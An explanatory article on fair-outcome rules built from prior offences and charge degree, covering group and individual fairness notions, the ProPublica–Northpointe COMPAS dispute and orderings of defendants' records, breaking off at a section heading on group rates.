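# Fair-outcome rules built from a few features, such as prior offences and charge degree

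## What a fair-outcome rule is and how group fairness is measured

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether decisions based on statistical models are fair to the people they affect, such as loan applicants or defendants awaiting trial. To call such a decision unfair, an auditor needs a standard for who should have received which outcome. One of the simplest standards is a fair-outcome rule, a short rule that uses a few recorded facts about a person to assign the outcome its designer considers fair. For criminal defendants, those facts are usually the prior count (the number of earlier offences on the person's record) and the charge degree (the legal seriousness of the current charge, coded most simply as felony or misdemeanour).

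Whether a risk score is fair to a defendant depends on the rule that defines the fair outcome. For example, a 24-year-old man faces a felony charge and has one prior offence. A risk tool gives him 6 out of 10, which its makers label "medium". One auditor counts any score above "low" as a high-risk label and adopts the rule "high risk if the charge is a felony and there are at least two priors". The man has only one prior, so the fair outcome for him is "not high risk", and the 6 is an error against him. A second auditor prefers the rule "high risk if the charge is a felony or there are at least three priors". Under that rule the man is high risk, and the same 6 is fair. Both auditors read the file correctly, but they disagree about what a felony charge and a single prior justify.

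The fair-outcome rule often goes unstated. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) found that many defendants in Broward County, Florida, had long criminal histories but low scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that officials used. Calling these scores low for such histories presupposes a view of what the scores should have been. Because the formula is secret, the researchers could not tell whether the scores came from typing errors, faulty calculation or no error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* makes the broader complaint that the literature has "a hole at its very center" because its scholars have not made clear what they think fairness requires.

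### Features, protected attributes and two kinds of proxy

A feature is a recorded fact about a person that a rule or model may use, such as age or prior count. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, by which an auditor compares groups. Discrimination law specifies the protected attributes in employment, credit and housing, but elsewhere the auditor has to choose them. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, point out that most work uses one attribute at a time, which can miss discrimination against Black women that doesn't appear among all women or all Black people.

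*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a decision rule as a function that takes a person's attributes and returns 0 or 1, say release or detain. A fair-outcome rule has the same form, but it is used to judge what happens to the person, not to determine it. For example, the first auditor's rule is F = 1 if the charge is a felony and priors ≥ 2, and F = 0 otherwise. Fair-outcome rules are one kind of fairness relation. A fairness relation uses chosen features to specify either who should get which outcome or who should be treated like whom.

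The legitimate features are those that a designer allows to justify different outcomes. Both auditors above allow prior count and charge degree and disallow age. The designer must also decide how each allowed feature counts. Mitchell and colleagues mention a pretrial tool that stops counting a missed court date against a defendant after a set time. The old record was still as accurate as before, so the designers had made a moral decision about how long a lapse should affect someone.

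"Proxy" has two easily confused meanings in these debates. A merit proxy is a measurable feature that stands in for something nobody can measure directly, such as what a person deserves or how dangerous they are. A group proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, analyses the group sense. On this account, a feature is a proxy for race to the degree that one can recreate race from it, as one often can from a ZIP code in a segregated city, whether or not a given model's output depends on that feature. Tschantz sets aside the use of reconviction in place of reoffending, which could also be called "proxying", as a separate problem.

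Prior count is a proxy in both senses. It stands in for dangerousness or blame, and it also carries information about race wherever police arrest people of different races at different rates for the same conduct. Corbett-Davies and Goel say this happens in the United States, particularly for low-level crimes such as minor drug use. Deleting the race column does not remove that information. A protected attribute can also serve as a merit proxy. Women commit fewer violent offences later on than men with similar criminal histories, so some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use separate risk tools for each sex. An argument over whether prior count "is a proxy" therefore can't be settled until the parties say what it is a proxy for.

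### The group-fairness notions

In the definitions below, D is the label a person receives (1 for high risk), Y is the later outcome (1 for a new arrest), S is the numerical score the label is based on, A is the protected attribute, and L is the set of legitimate features. Each condition must hold for every pair of groups a and b.

| Notion | Condition | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | P(D=1 ∣ A=a) = P(D=1 ∣ A=b) | Each group receives the high-risk label at the same rate. |
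| Conditional statistical parity | P(D=1 ∣ L=l, A=a) = P(D=1 ∣ L=l, A=b), for every l | Among people with the same legitimate features, each group receives the label at the same rate. |
| Equal opportunity | P(D=1 ∣ Y=1, A=a) = P(D=1 ∣ Y=1, A=b) | Of those later rearrested, the same share in each group had the label (equal true positive rates). |
| Equalised odds | P(D=1 ∣ Y=y, A=a) = P(D=1 ∣ Y=y, A=b), for y = 0 and y = 1 | True positive rates are equal across groups, and so are false positive rates. |
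| Predictive parity | P(Y=1 ∣ D=1, A=a) = P(Y=1 ∣ D=1, A=b) | Of those with the label, the same share in each group goes on to a new arrest. |
| Calibration | P(Y=1 ∣ S=s, A=a) = P(Y=1 ∣ S=s, A=b), for every s | At any given score, the rearrest rate is the same in each group. |

All six compare groups; individual fairness, the requirement that people who are similar for the task be treated similarly, compares persons.

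The meaning of equal opportunity depends on how D and Y are coded. Here the "positive" label is a burden. If an analyst instead codes release and no rearrest as positive, equal opportunity means that the same share of defendants who are not rearrested goes free in each group, which is equality of false positive rates in the coding above. The analyst also chooses what Y measures. Court studies mostly use rearrest, but an auditor with a fair-outcome rule can use F instead and check whether the labels depart from F more often in one group.

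Conditional statistical parity exists because a gap in plain statistical parity is hard to interpret. Ferrara (2026) explains in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that a model's output may correlate with gender only because gender correlates with a feature relevant to the task, such as education. In court, if one group more often faces felony charges, a rule that ignores race can still give that group more high-risk labels. The conditional version compares defendants across groups who share the same relevant features, such as a felony charge and two priors. The result therefore depends on which features the designer includes in L, the set of features that must match.

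Authors use "calibration" to mean different things, an example of what Mitchell and colleagues call the field's "wildly inconsistent" terminology. Corbett-Davies and Goel use it as in the table. The philosopher Hedden, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets a stricter condition called "calibration within groups": the rate at each score must be the same in each group and must also equal the score, so that exactly 30% of the people scored 0.3 turn out positive. A score from 1 to 10 cannot meet that condition as it stands. Other authors use "calibration" for predictive parity of a yes-or-no label, while the Stanford entry uses "predictive parity" for the score-by-score condition. Comparing two papers therefore requires checking their formulas, because the same name can refer to different conditions.

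Calibration does not guarantee fairness either. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to lend less to minority applicants, so it bases its risk scores on neighbourhood alone and ignores income and credit history. If majority and minority applicants default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, but the bank still denies loans to creditworthy people in high-risk neighbourhoods. The fault is in the bank's choice of features, and a calibration test cannot detect it.

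### The COMPAS data

Barenstein, an economist who checked the records of the Broward defendants in 2019, called them perhaps the most widely used data set in algorithmic fairness. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the US news organisation used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had scored in 2013 and 2014. The county uses COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial, so the reporters kept the 11,757 people scored at that stage. The tool draws on a questionnaire but does not use race as an input. It gives scores from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is "low", 5 to 7 is "medium" and 8 to 10 is "high".

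The reporters then matched each person, by name and date of birth, to the county's criminal records up to 1 April 2016. They found an error rate of 3.75% in a random sample of 400 cases. Most fair-outcome rules for defendants use two of the resulting columns, both described in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021). `priors_count` is the number of prior offences and runs from 0 to 38. `c_charge_degree` records whether the charge that led to the scoring was a felony (F) or a misdemeanour (M). Responsibly's *Demo*, a re-run of ProPublica's analysis in a software library, shows two of the cleaning steps behind the second column. The analysts dropped ordinary traffic offences, coded O, and cases where the charge and arrest dates were more than 30 days apart, because they assumed these cases had the wrong offence.

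The outcome column records rearrest, so a person who commits a burglary and is never caught is counted as not reoffending. ProPublica counted new arrests within two years, leaving out traffic tickets, some municipal violations and arrests for missing a court hearing. The *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS) Datasheet* adds that the data include only local charges, so someone with a long record in another county can appear to have no priors, and an arrest elsewhere does not count as recidivism.

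Studies that use COMPAS data do not all use the same records. ProPublica had 7,214 people in its error-rate tables and 6,172 in its main regression. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) uses 60,789 observations from probation and pretrial services. Like ProPublica, it treats a score of 5 or more as high risk.

The most popular file also contains a mistake. People screened after 1 April 2014 could not have two full years of follow-up, and *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica correctly removed those with no new arrest but kept the 998 who had one. Removing those 998 people lowers the two-year rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

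### ProPublica against Northpointe

ProPublica found that error rates differed by race. Among defendants who were not rearrested within two years, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who were rearrested, 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had received a low score. The table lists these rates alongside the other quantities that the notions above require, calculated from ProPublica's published counts.

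| Quantity | Notion it tests | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share scored medium or high | Statistical parity | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| True positive rate | Equal opportunity | 72.0% | 52.3% |
| False positive rate | Equalised odds, with the row above | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Share of medium and high scorers rearrested | Predictive parity | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Share of all defendants rearrested (base rate) | None | 51.4% | 39.4% |

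In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. Northpointe used the fourth row of the table to argue that a medium or high score meant much the same for both groups, since the people who received one were rearrested at similar rates. It added that overall accuracy was similar too (64% for Black and 67% for white defendants in this file). ProPublica had used the same table but grouped people by what they later did and compared their scores, while Northpointe grouped them by score and compared what they later did.

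The two are easy to confuse. The Stanford entry defines the false positive rate as the share of people predicted to have a trait who turn out not to have it. That is one minus the figure in the fourth row, the kind of measure Northpointe used, and it is 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white defendants. The correct denominator is the number of people without the trait, and using the wrong one reverses the racial gap in "false positives".

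Barenstein's correction does not change ProPublica's main finding. The false positive rates stay the same, because they are calculated only from people without a new arrest, and the false negative rates barely change. The predictive values and base rates in the original file are too high. After the correction, the predictive values fall to 55% for Black defendants and 49% for white defendants, and the base rates fall to 43% and 30%.

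Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had lumped medium and high scores together. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replied that the disparity grew when only high scores were counted. Black defendants who were not rearrested were then three times as likely as white ones to be labelled high risk. Northpointe's other objection was that ProPublica had neglected base rates. ProPublica pointed to a regression that held prior count, charge degree, age, sex and later rearrest fixed, in which Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score. This is close to conditional statistical parity, with ProPublica choosing the features to hold fixed. In that model, each extra prior multiplied the odds of a higher score by about 1.3, and a misdemeanour charge in place of a felony multiplied them by about 0.7. ProPublica also cited likelihood ratios, which measure how far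 a score should shift an estimate from the base rate, and concluded that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. This argument was weaker, because ProPublica's own table gives reoffending rates of 59% for white defendants with higher scores and 63% for Black defendants with them.

Rudin and colleagues reject the regression because COMPAS seems to depend nonlinearly on age, which the regression did not capture. They also built a model that uses only age and found it as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. A gap in error rates therefore does not show which feature produced it.

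Unequal base rates are what set the criteria against each other. Let p be the share of a group that is later rearrested, TPR its true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate. Out of every N people, the label correctly marks p·N·TPR and wrongly marks (1 − p)·N·FPR, so the share of labelled people who are rearrested is

p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR).

If two groups have the same TPR and FPR, as equalised odds requires, this share is larger in the group with the larger p. If COMPAS had the error rates of the whole Broward file in both groups (a TPR of 62.6% and an FPR of 32.3%), then with the base rates in the table, 67% of Black defendants labelled higher risk would be rearrested, compared with 56% of white ones. Predictive parity would then fail by a wider margin than it does now. Equalising the predictive figures would make the error rates differ again. The conflict disappears if base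 rates are equal or prediction is perfect, but courts can't count on either. Kleinberg and colleagues and, separately, Chouldechova proved results of this kind in 2016, known in the literature as the impossibility result. Green and Hu, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, think the name overstates a conflict between statistics, and that reading it as an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory".

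Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that when the distribution of risk differs between groups, using one cut-off for everybody will generally produce different error rates, even if the risk estimates are perfectly accurate. Forcing the rates to match often means labelling some low-risk members of one group as high risk and some high-risk members of another as low risk. They would rather treat similarly risky people alike. That is also a judgement about who ought to get which outcome, and it treats estimated risk as the only legitimate feature. In Broward, the risk estimates can be tested only against arrests.

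## Three ways to turn features into a fairness relation

A designer who has chosen prior count and charge degree as the legitimate features can use them to specify the fair outcome for each defendant, to mark which defendants are alike, or to rank defendants so that nobody fares worse than someone with a more serious record. The four invented defendants below show how much the choice matters. A risk tool scores each of them from 1 to 10, and a score of 5 or more means a high-risk label. The file also records age, which the designer does not accept as a reason for different outcomes.

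| Defendant | Charge | Priors | Age | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Felony | 3 | 41 | 4 | Not high risk |
| Baker | Felony | 1 | 22 | 6 | High risk |
| Cole | Misdemeanour | 5 | 35 | 7 | High risk |
| Diaz | Felony | 1 | 45 | 3 | Not high risk |

### A fair outcome for each person

An auditor can apply a fair-outcome rule to one file at a time, and a violation is any defendant whose label differs from the one the rule assigns. Under the rule "high risk if the charge is a felony and there are at least two priors", only Adams is high risk, so the tool's label is too lenient for Adams, too harsh for Baker and Cole, and right for Diaz. Under the rule "high risk if the charge is a felony or there are at least three priors", all four are high risk, so the tool's label is too lenient for Adams and Diaz. The designer chooses the features, the cut-off for priors and whether to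 combine the conditions with "and" or "or".

Telukunta and Nadendla (2021), in *Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions*, turn this into a formal standard. Let f(x) be the outcome that an expert auditor considers fair for person x, and g(x) the outcome the system gives. The system is ε-noncomparatively fair if

d(g(x), f(x)) < ε for every x,

where d measures the distance between two outcomes. If the outcomes are scores, ε is a tolerance. Yes-or-no labels are either identical or a full unit apart, so any ε up to 1 demands complete agreement with the auditor. In their example, the auditor would grant a loan to anyone who has cleared all debts and has reasonably valuable collateral. An earlier paper, *On the Identification of Fair Auditors to Evaluate Recommender Systems* (2020), uses the term "intrinsic fair relation" for the rule an auditor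 carries around in this way, and the later latent assessment model treats people's answers about fairness as comparisons with such a rule.

### Who counts as alike

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave individual fairness its standard mathematical form. Their starting point is a metric, a function d(x, y) that measures how different two people are for the task at hand. A classifier M gives each person a probability distribution over outcomes, and it is fair if

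D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair x and y,

where D is a distance between distributions. This is a Lipschitz condition, a limit on how quickly a function may change as its input changes. With only two outcomes it becomes simpler, as Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, point out: the gap between two people's chances of the positive outcome may not exceed the distance between them.

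Someone has to choose the distance d between defendants' records. Suppose the designer adds 0.1 for each prior by which two defendants differ and 0.3 if their charges differ, up to a maximum of 1. Baker and Diaz are then at distance 0, Adams is 0.2 from each of them, and Cole is 0.5 from Adams and 0.7 from the other two. Dividing the tool's scores by ten puts treatment on the same scale. A violation always involves two people, whose treatment differs by more than the distance between their records. Baker and Diaz are the only such pair, because their treatment differs by 0.3 and their distance is 0. Besides the features, the designer has chosen their weights and the overall scale, which sets how large a difference in treatment a given difference in record can justify.

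Under this condition, a tool that assigned yes-or-no labels without any randomness would have to give all four defendants the same label, because opposite labels are a full unit apart and no two of these defendants are that different. Adams's and Baker's scores, 0.4 and 0.6, are as close as the metric requires, but they fall on opposite sides of the cut-off at 5. Räz (2023) warns in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* that a cut-off can turn individually fair scores into individually unfair decisions. Dwork and colleagues avoid this by randomising, but for a court that would mean assigning some labels by lot. Fair-outcome rules with a cut-off have the same problem. The first rule above assigns opposite outcomes to a felony defendant with one prior and another with two, although they are only 0.1 apart.

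A designer who does not want to set weights can use exact matching instead. The distance d(x, y) is 0 if two people match on every chosen feature and 1 if they do not. The Lipschitz condition then requires the same treatment for people who match and places no constraint on pairs who do not. The treatment of Baker and Diaz still violates the condition, because each has a felony charge and one prior.

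Exact equality demands less as the feature list grows. A common version counts two people as similar if all their non-sensitive attributes are identical. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls this too permissive, because some of those attributes, such as ZIP codes, may be proxies for group membership. Räz points out that with enough features, a decision-maker can treat each individual however it likes. Once age is on the list, for example, Baker and Diaz no longer match, so the tool doesn't violate the rule by treating them differently. The name "individual fairness" may also be misleading. Räz reports an argument by Reuben Binns that it is really a kind of group fairness, since it puts people with the same features into one group.

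Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying the metric is among the hardest parts of their approach. They want it to be public and open to revision, and they expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to set it, not the business that makes the decisions. They also suggest that machine learning could help produce the metric, with people judging comparisons across groups, or that a panel of experts could rate pairs of people.

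Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, argues against using machine learning to choose the similarity metric. If a second model decides which features make people similar, someone must check that this model is fair too. Checking it with the Lipschitz condition would require another metric, and so on indefinitely. Equally accurate models may also rely on different features and so produce different metrics, with no principled way to choose between them. Others have tried to learn similarity from people's answers, but those answers depend on the same disputed judgement. For prior count and charge degree, somebody has to decide whether a felony charge makes as much difference as three priors. The metric above assumes that it does.

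Even with an agreed metric, the Lipschitz condition permits very different scoring rules. A tool that gives every defendant the same score satisfies it under any metric. The metric also measures only how similar people are, not who should score higher. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, one advertiser uses a measure of similar creditworthiness to reach people with good credit, and another uses the same measure to reach people with bad credit. Räz shows that a decision-maker can even reverse the order of scores within a range and stay individually fair, as long as people who were close remain close. The condition likewise allows Baker to have a higher risk score than Adams, even though they face the same charge and Adams has two more priors.

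### Who may not fare worse than whom

An ordering of records by seriousness supplies the missing direction. One record is at least as serious as another if it has at least as many priors and at least as serious a charge. A person whose record is at least as serious as another person's must never receive a lower risk score, and any pair in which this happens is a violation. The designer chooses the features and the direction in which each one counts, but doesn't need to set weights or cut-offs.

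The table applies the metric and the ordering to all six pairs.

| Pair | Distance | Gap in score ÷ 10 | Lipschitz condition | Ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and Baker | 0.2 | 0.2 | Satisfied | Violated: Baker scores higher with fewer priors |
| Adams and Diaz | 0.2 | 0.1 | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Baker and Diaz | 0 | 0.3 | Violated | Violated: equal records, unequal scores |
| Adams and Cole | 0.5 | 0.3 | Satisfied | No comparison |
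| Baker and Cole | 0.7 | 0.1 | Satisfied | No comparison |
| Cole and Diaz | 0.7 | 0.4 | Satisfied | No comparison |

The ordering has no entry for half the pairs, all of which involve Cole, who has the most priors and the least serious charge. Mathematicians call such a relation a partial order. Cole could receive any score from 1 to 10 without violating it. The ordering needs no weights if the designer is content to leave cases like Cole's undecided. To compare Cole with the others, the designer has to decide how many priors a felony charge is worth. If it is worth three, Adams has six points and Cole has five, so Cole's higher score is a violation. If it is worth one, Adams has four points to Cole's five, and Cole's higher score is allowed.

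The comparisons in the ordering are less controversial than a fair-outcome rule. Any yes-or-no rule that respects the ordering consists of two cut-offs on priors, one for felony defendants and one for misdemeanour defendants, with the felony cut-off no higher than the other. "Felony and at least two priors" sets the felony cut-off at two and never labels a misdemeanour defendant high risk. "Felony or at least three priors" sets the cut-offs at zero and three. Auditors who hold these two rules disagree about Baker, Cole and Diaz, but both rules respect the ordering, so both auditors would object to labelling Baker high risk but not Adams.

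In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) call a treatment fair if it is a monotonic function of a person's "worthiness", meaning that it never falls as worthiness rises. Following Aristotle, they use worthiness for the quantity that determines who counts as equal for the task. The treatment can stay the same over a range of worthiness, as in an income tax whose rate rises in steps. For defendants, they suggest that worthiness might combine the type of crime with the probability of reoffending. Because worthiness is a single number, everyone can be compared, including Cole, but someone must first decide how to combine its parts. Bothmann and colleagues acknowledge this, describing equality as always the result of a normative stipulation.

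*Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) instead defines merit by results. It requires that a decision-maker never favour a worse applicant over a better one, a rule that later papers call meritocratic fairness. The paper studies an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among k applicants and sees results only for those it chooses. Applicant j's merit is the expected reward from choosing j, such as the chance that j repays a loan. The algorithm is δ-fair if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it never gives applicant j a higher chance of selection than applicant j′ unless j's expected reward is higher. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016) adds that an algorithm can meet the strictest form of this requirement without knowing anybody's group.

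An algorithm that already knew everyone's merit could satisfy the condition without performing any worse, but learning fairly is slow because the algorithm must treat applicants alike until it is confident which is better. In the simplest setting, Joseph and colleagues show that fair learning needs on the order of k³ rounds before it does appreciably better than chance, compared with k rounds without the fairness condition. If merit depends on an unknown "and" of several yes-or-no features, such as "felony and at least two priors", the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of candidate features. A designer can avoid this search by naming the two features in advance, but must then assume they are the right ones.

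Joseph and colleagues also let merit depend on the applicant's population. For example, a test score may mean less among wealthy students who have had tutors. An ordering on raw prior counts cannot adjust for such differences, because it gives a prior the same weight whoever has it.

Lawyers call a related form of argument a fortiori reasoning: if a court detained one person, it has all the more reason to detain someone with a more serious record. *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) extends a formal model of precedent by the philosopher John Horty to outcomes on a scale. Past decisions then limit the score a new person can receive, without a formula for the score. The paper's example uses age, prior count and sex, and treats being younger, having more priors and being male as signs of higher risk. Suppose the past cases are a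 30-year-old woman with one prior and a score of 5, and a 20-year-old man with four priors and a score of 8. A 25-year-old woman with two priors must then score at least 5, because she is younger than the first woman and has more priors. She must score no more than 8, because the man is younger than she is, has more priors and is male.

Precedents can also conflict. Adams has the same charge as Baker and more priors, so if Baker's 6 is a precedent, Adams must score at least 6. But if Adams's 4 is also a precedent, Baker must score no more than 4. The court can't keep both scores, but the a fortiori principle alone does not determine which one it should change.

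### Does unfairness need a comparison?

An auditor can find a violation of a fair-outcome rule by looking at a single defendant, but needs at least two to find a violation of a similarity relation or an ordering. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* that this difference separates fairness from accuracy. They imagine a university applicant who is turned down, studies at a similar institution and graduates with distinction. This success shows that the first university misjudged the applicant, but not that it was unfair. The applicant has a stronger complaint of unfairness if a friend from the same school got in with lower grades and test scores.

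They make this a formal requirement. A fairness notion takes a decision rule and a population and returns "fair" or "unfair". If everyone in the population has the same features, the answer must be "fair", because there is nothing to compare. On this view, a fair-outcome rule does not measure fairness. Checking the tool's labels against "felony and at least two priors" counts errors one defendant at a time, which is the same calculation as checking them against rearrest, but with a different column.

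Ben-David and colleagues then distinguish individual from group fairness by whether finite evidence can prove unfairness. Under an individual notion, a small set of people and the decisions about them are enough to prove it, whatever is later learned about anyone else. Adams and Baker are such a set for the ordering, and Baker and Diaz are one for exact equality. No such proof is possible under a group notion. If high-risk labels are more common in one group, adding or removing defendants can restore statistical parity without changing anything that happened to Baker. So a member of a disadvantaged group can know that a tool fails a group test and still be unable to show that their own treatment was unfair.

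Ben-David and colleagues also propose a convexity requirement, under which anyone whose features lie between those of people who received a favourable decision should receive one too. If a court releases felony defendants with one prior offence and with five, it must also release one with three. Proving a violation can take more than two people, but with d numerical features it never takes more than d + 2, so a two-feature rule needs at most four.

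They also ask that an individual notion identify the mistreated person. The Lipschitz condition shows that Baker and Diaz received different treatment but not which of them has a complaint, which a court needs to know. One remedy is to specify which outcome is worse. The high-risk label is a burden, so the complaint would be Baker's. Meritocratic fairness already identifies the mistreated person, although the formula that Ben-David and colleagues print for it is stricter than the original. Joseph and colleagues allow a decision-maker to treat a better and a worse candidate alike. The printed formula counts that as unfair, so no yes-or-no rule could satisfy it for people at three or more levels of merit.

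The reply in defence of fair-outcome rules draws on a much older philosophical distinction. Comparative justice concerns how a person fares relative to others, whereas non-comparative justice concerns whether a person gets what they are due, regardless of anyone else. Telukunta and Nadendla place their standard in the non-comparative tradition. If Baker deserves a "not high risk" label, then labelling Baker high risk is unjust, even if Baker is the only defendant in the county that year. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge this tradition but reserve the word "fairness" for comparisons, so part of the disagreement is about vocabulary.

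The choice of standard also affects what a court should do after finding a violation. Comparative standards allow levelling down. Labelling Diaz high risk as well would give Baker and Diaz equal treatment, but Diaz would lose and nobody would gain. Ben-David and colleagues describe the general case, in which many similar people apply and only one gets the favourable decision. Nearly everyone has a complaint, yet the smallest correction is to take the favourable decision away from the person who got it. The rule "felony and at least two priors" prevents this, because under it neither Baker nor Diaz is high risk, so Baker's label is the one to correct.

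Philosophers disagree about whether comparative or non-comparative justice governs punishment. Avraham and Statman give a purely non-comparative account of a man who is justly punished while Eve escapes her punishment. He may protest, but no more than any bystander could, because her escape does him no injustice. Thomas Hurka, in *desert holistic and individualistic* (2014), argues that desert depends on comparisons as well as on facts about the individual, and examines how the two fit together in punishment and in the distribution of goods. *Distributive Justice* defines comparative fairness as requiring that if one person gets 10% of what she is due, everyone else does too, while full fairness requires that each person gets all of it. A tool that labelled all four defendants high risk would be comparatively fair under exact equality but, if the felony-and-two-priors rule is right, fully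 fair only to Adams.

In the non-comparative answer, a fair-outcome rule measures justice only if it captures what people are due, and a rule made from two features might simply record its author's opinion. Telukunta and Nadendla accept that if the auditor discriminates, the auditor's f is no longer a fair relation. They also show how a system's fairness depends on the auditor's. Suppose the auditor's outcomes for any two similar people differ by less than δ, and the system stays within ε of the auditor. The system's outcomes for two such people then differ by less than 2ε + δ: up to ε between the system and the auditor for each person, plus up to δ between the auditor's outcomes for the two people. In much the same way, a system that closely follows a biased auditor is biased too.

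The converse is false, although Telukunta and Nadendla write that a bank which departs from the auditor's rule cannot be individually fair. A bank that refuses everyone treats similar applicants alike, yet it departs from the rule whenever it refuses someone the auditor would accept. The original result also has limits. If the auditor uses a cut-off on priors, defendants who differ by a single prior can get different outcomes, so δ is no longer small. A tool that always agrees with a two-feature rule still gives the same label to everyone with the same values for those features.

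### An ordering applied to the COMPAS data

van Woerkom and colleagues tested whether the Broward scores respect an ordering, using 11,671 rows of ProPublica's records. They chose five features. Being male and having more priors counted towards higher risk, while greater age at assessment, greater age at first arrest and having a partner counted towards lower risk. Charge degree was not on the list. A case is inconsistent if the other cases, together with its own score, force a lower limit above its upper limit. In practice, that happens when someone whose features all point to equal or higher risk has a lower score, or when someone whose features all point to equal or lower risk has a higher one.

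The researchers examined COMPAS's three risk scores: failure to appear in court, general recidivism and violent recidivism. They tested each as a raw number, as a score from 1 to 10 and as low, medium or high. They also tried setting the directions by hand, with a linear regression and from simple correlations. Across all 27 combinations, between 0% and 14% of cases were consistent. With the directions set by hand, the figures were 0% for every raw score, 1% or 2% for the scores from 1 to 10, and 3% to 7% for the three broad categories.

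ProPublica's regression found that COMPAS scores rise with prior count, although these figures might suggest that the scores have little to do with age or criminal history. The test is severe because one contradiction among thousands of comparisons makes a case inconsistent, and each contradiction counts against both people involved. A single young man with a very long record and a score of 1 would contradict every less serious case with a higher score, and Rudin and colleagues found defendants with long histories and low scores in these data. The percentages therefore show how few cases are free of any contradiction, not how often the tool puts two defendants in the wrong order.

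van Woerkom and colleagues blame the low figures mainly on missing features. According to the developer's guide, the violent recidivism score is a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of noncompliance, and a scale for work and education. A weighted sum cannot violate the ordering on its own inputs, since raising one input while holding the others fixed always moves the score the same way. But the last three inputs are not in ProPublica's data. The researchers show the effect with the 30-year-old woman from their earlier example, who has one prior and a score of 5. If the 25-year-old with two priors scored 4, she would appear to break the ordering. Now suppose that COMPAS also uses a drug-problem scale, on which the older woman has 8 and the younger one 4. Neither record is then more serious on every feature, and the contradiction disappears. The general recidivism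 score does use a drug scale.

The explanation is plausible, but the test cannot confirm it without the missing columns. Wrongly entered answers would also produce contradictions, and Rudin and colleagues had already raised that possibility.

A second test used features closer to the tool's real inputs. COMPAS also recommends a supervision level from 1 to 4, which depends mainly on the general and violent recidivism scores. When the researchers set the directions by hand and used the three risk scores as features, 84% of about 12,000 recommendations were consistent using raw scores, 100% using scores from 1 to 10, and 72% using the broad categories. Consistency was far higher than in the first test, which supports the missing-features explanation, because the auditor's list of features now resembled the tool's. The choice of direction still mattered. When a linear regression set the directions,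 consistency fell to 22% on the scores from 1 to 10 and to 0% on the broad categories.

The perfect score is partly due to an error in the data. Converting raw scores to a ten-point scale should preserve their order, so it can't remove a real contradiction. But in one pair of contradictory cases, a raw general recidivism score of 0.14 became a 7 and a lower one, 0.11, became an 8, which made the cases incomparable. Only 23% of the general recidivism conversions were consistent with one another. Van Woerkom and colleagues could not establish whether the error came from the conversion, the data entry or the use of several different scales. The 84% figure is therefore safer, though it would also be less reliable if clerks had entered the raw scores wrongly.

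An apparent violation may result from the auditor's short feature list. In any ordering of this kind, adding a feature can only remove comparisons, because a record that is at least as serious on the longer list is also at least as serious on the shorter one. If the designer adds age to the four defendants' ordering and counts youth as higher risk, both of the tool's violations disappear. Baker's higher score is now permitted because Baker is much younger than Diaz. Baker and Adams become incomparable because Adams has more priors but Baker is younger.

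Finding the missing feature explains a violation but does not excuse it. The tool's maker can make almost any decision pass by adding features to the list, so the auditor has to ask whether each added feature is a legitimate reason for different outcomes. The designer in this case had ruled out age, so Baker still has the same complaint, even if Baker now knows why the tool assigned a 6.

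## How the choice of features decides which group notions hold

Adding a feature to an ordering can only remove violations, but adding one to a rule can widen, close or reverse the gap between two groups. A rule that uses only certain features gives the same label to everyone with the same values for those features. Any difference between groups in how often people get the label must therefore come from how common each combination of values is in each group.

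For example, suppose a county sorts its defendants into four cells by prior count and charge degree, and groups A and B each have 1,000 defendants. Suppose also that within each cell, both groups have the same rearrest rate, so knowing a person's group doesn't help predict rearrest once the cell is known.

| Cell | People in A | People in B | Rearrest rate | Rearrested in A | Rearrested in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
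| 0–2 priors, misdemeanour | 400 | 500 | 20% | 80 | 100 |
| 0–2 priors, felony | 200 | 300 | 30% | 60 | 90 |
| 3+ priors, misdemeanour | 150 | 100 | 50% | 75 | 50 |
| 3+ priors, felony | 250 | 100 | 60% | 150 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 | 36.5% in A, 30% in B | 365 | 300 |

Three designers propose three rules for the high-risk label: "felony", "3+ priors" and "felony and 3+ priors".

### Equal treatment within cells, unequal rates overall

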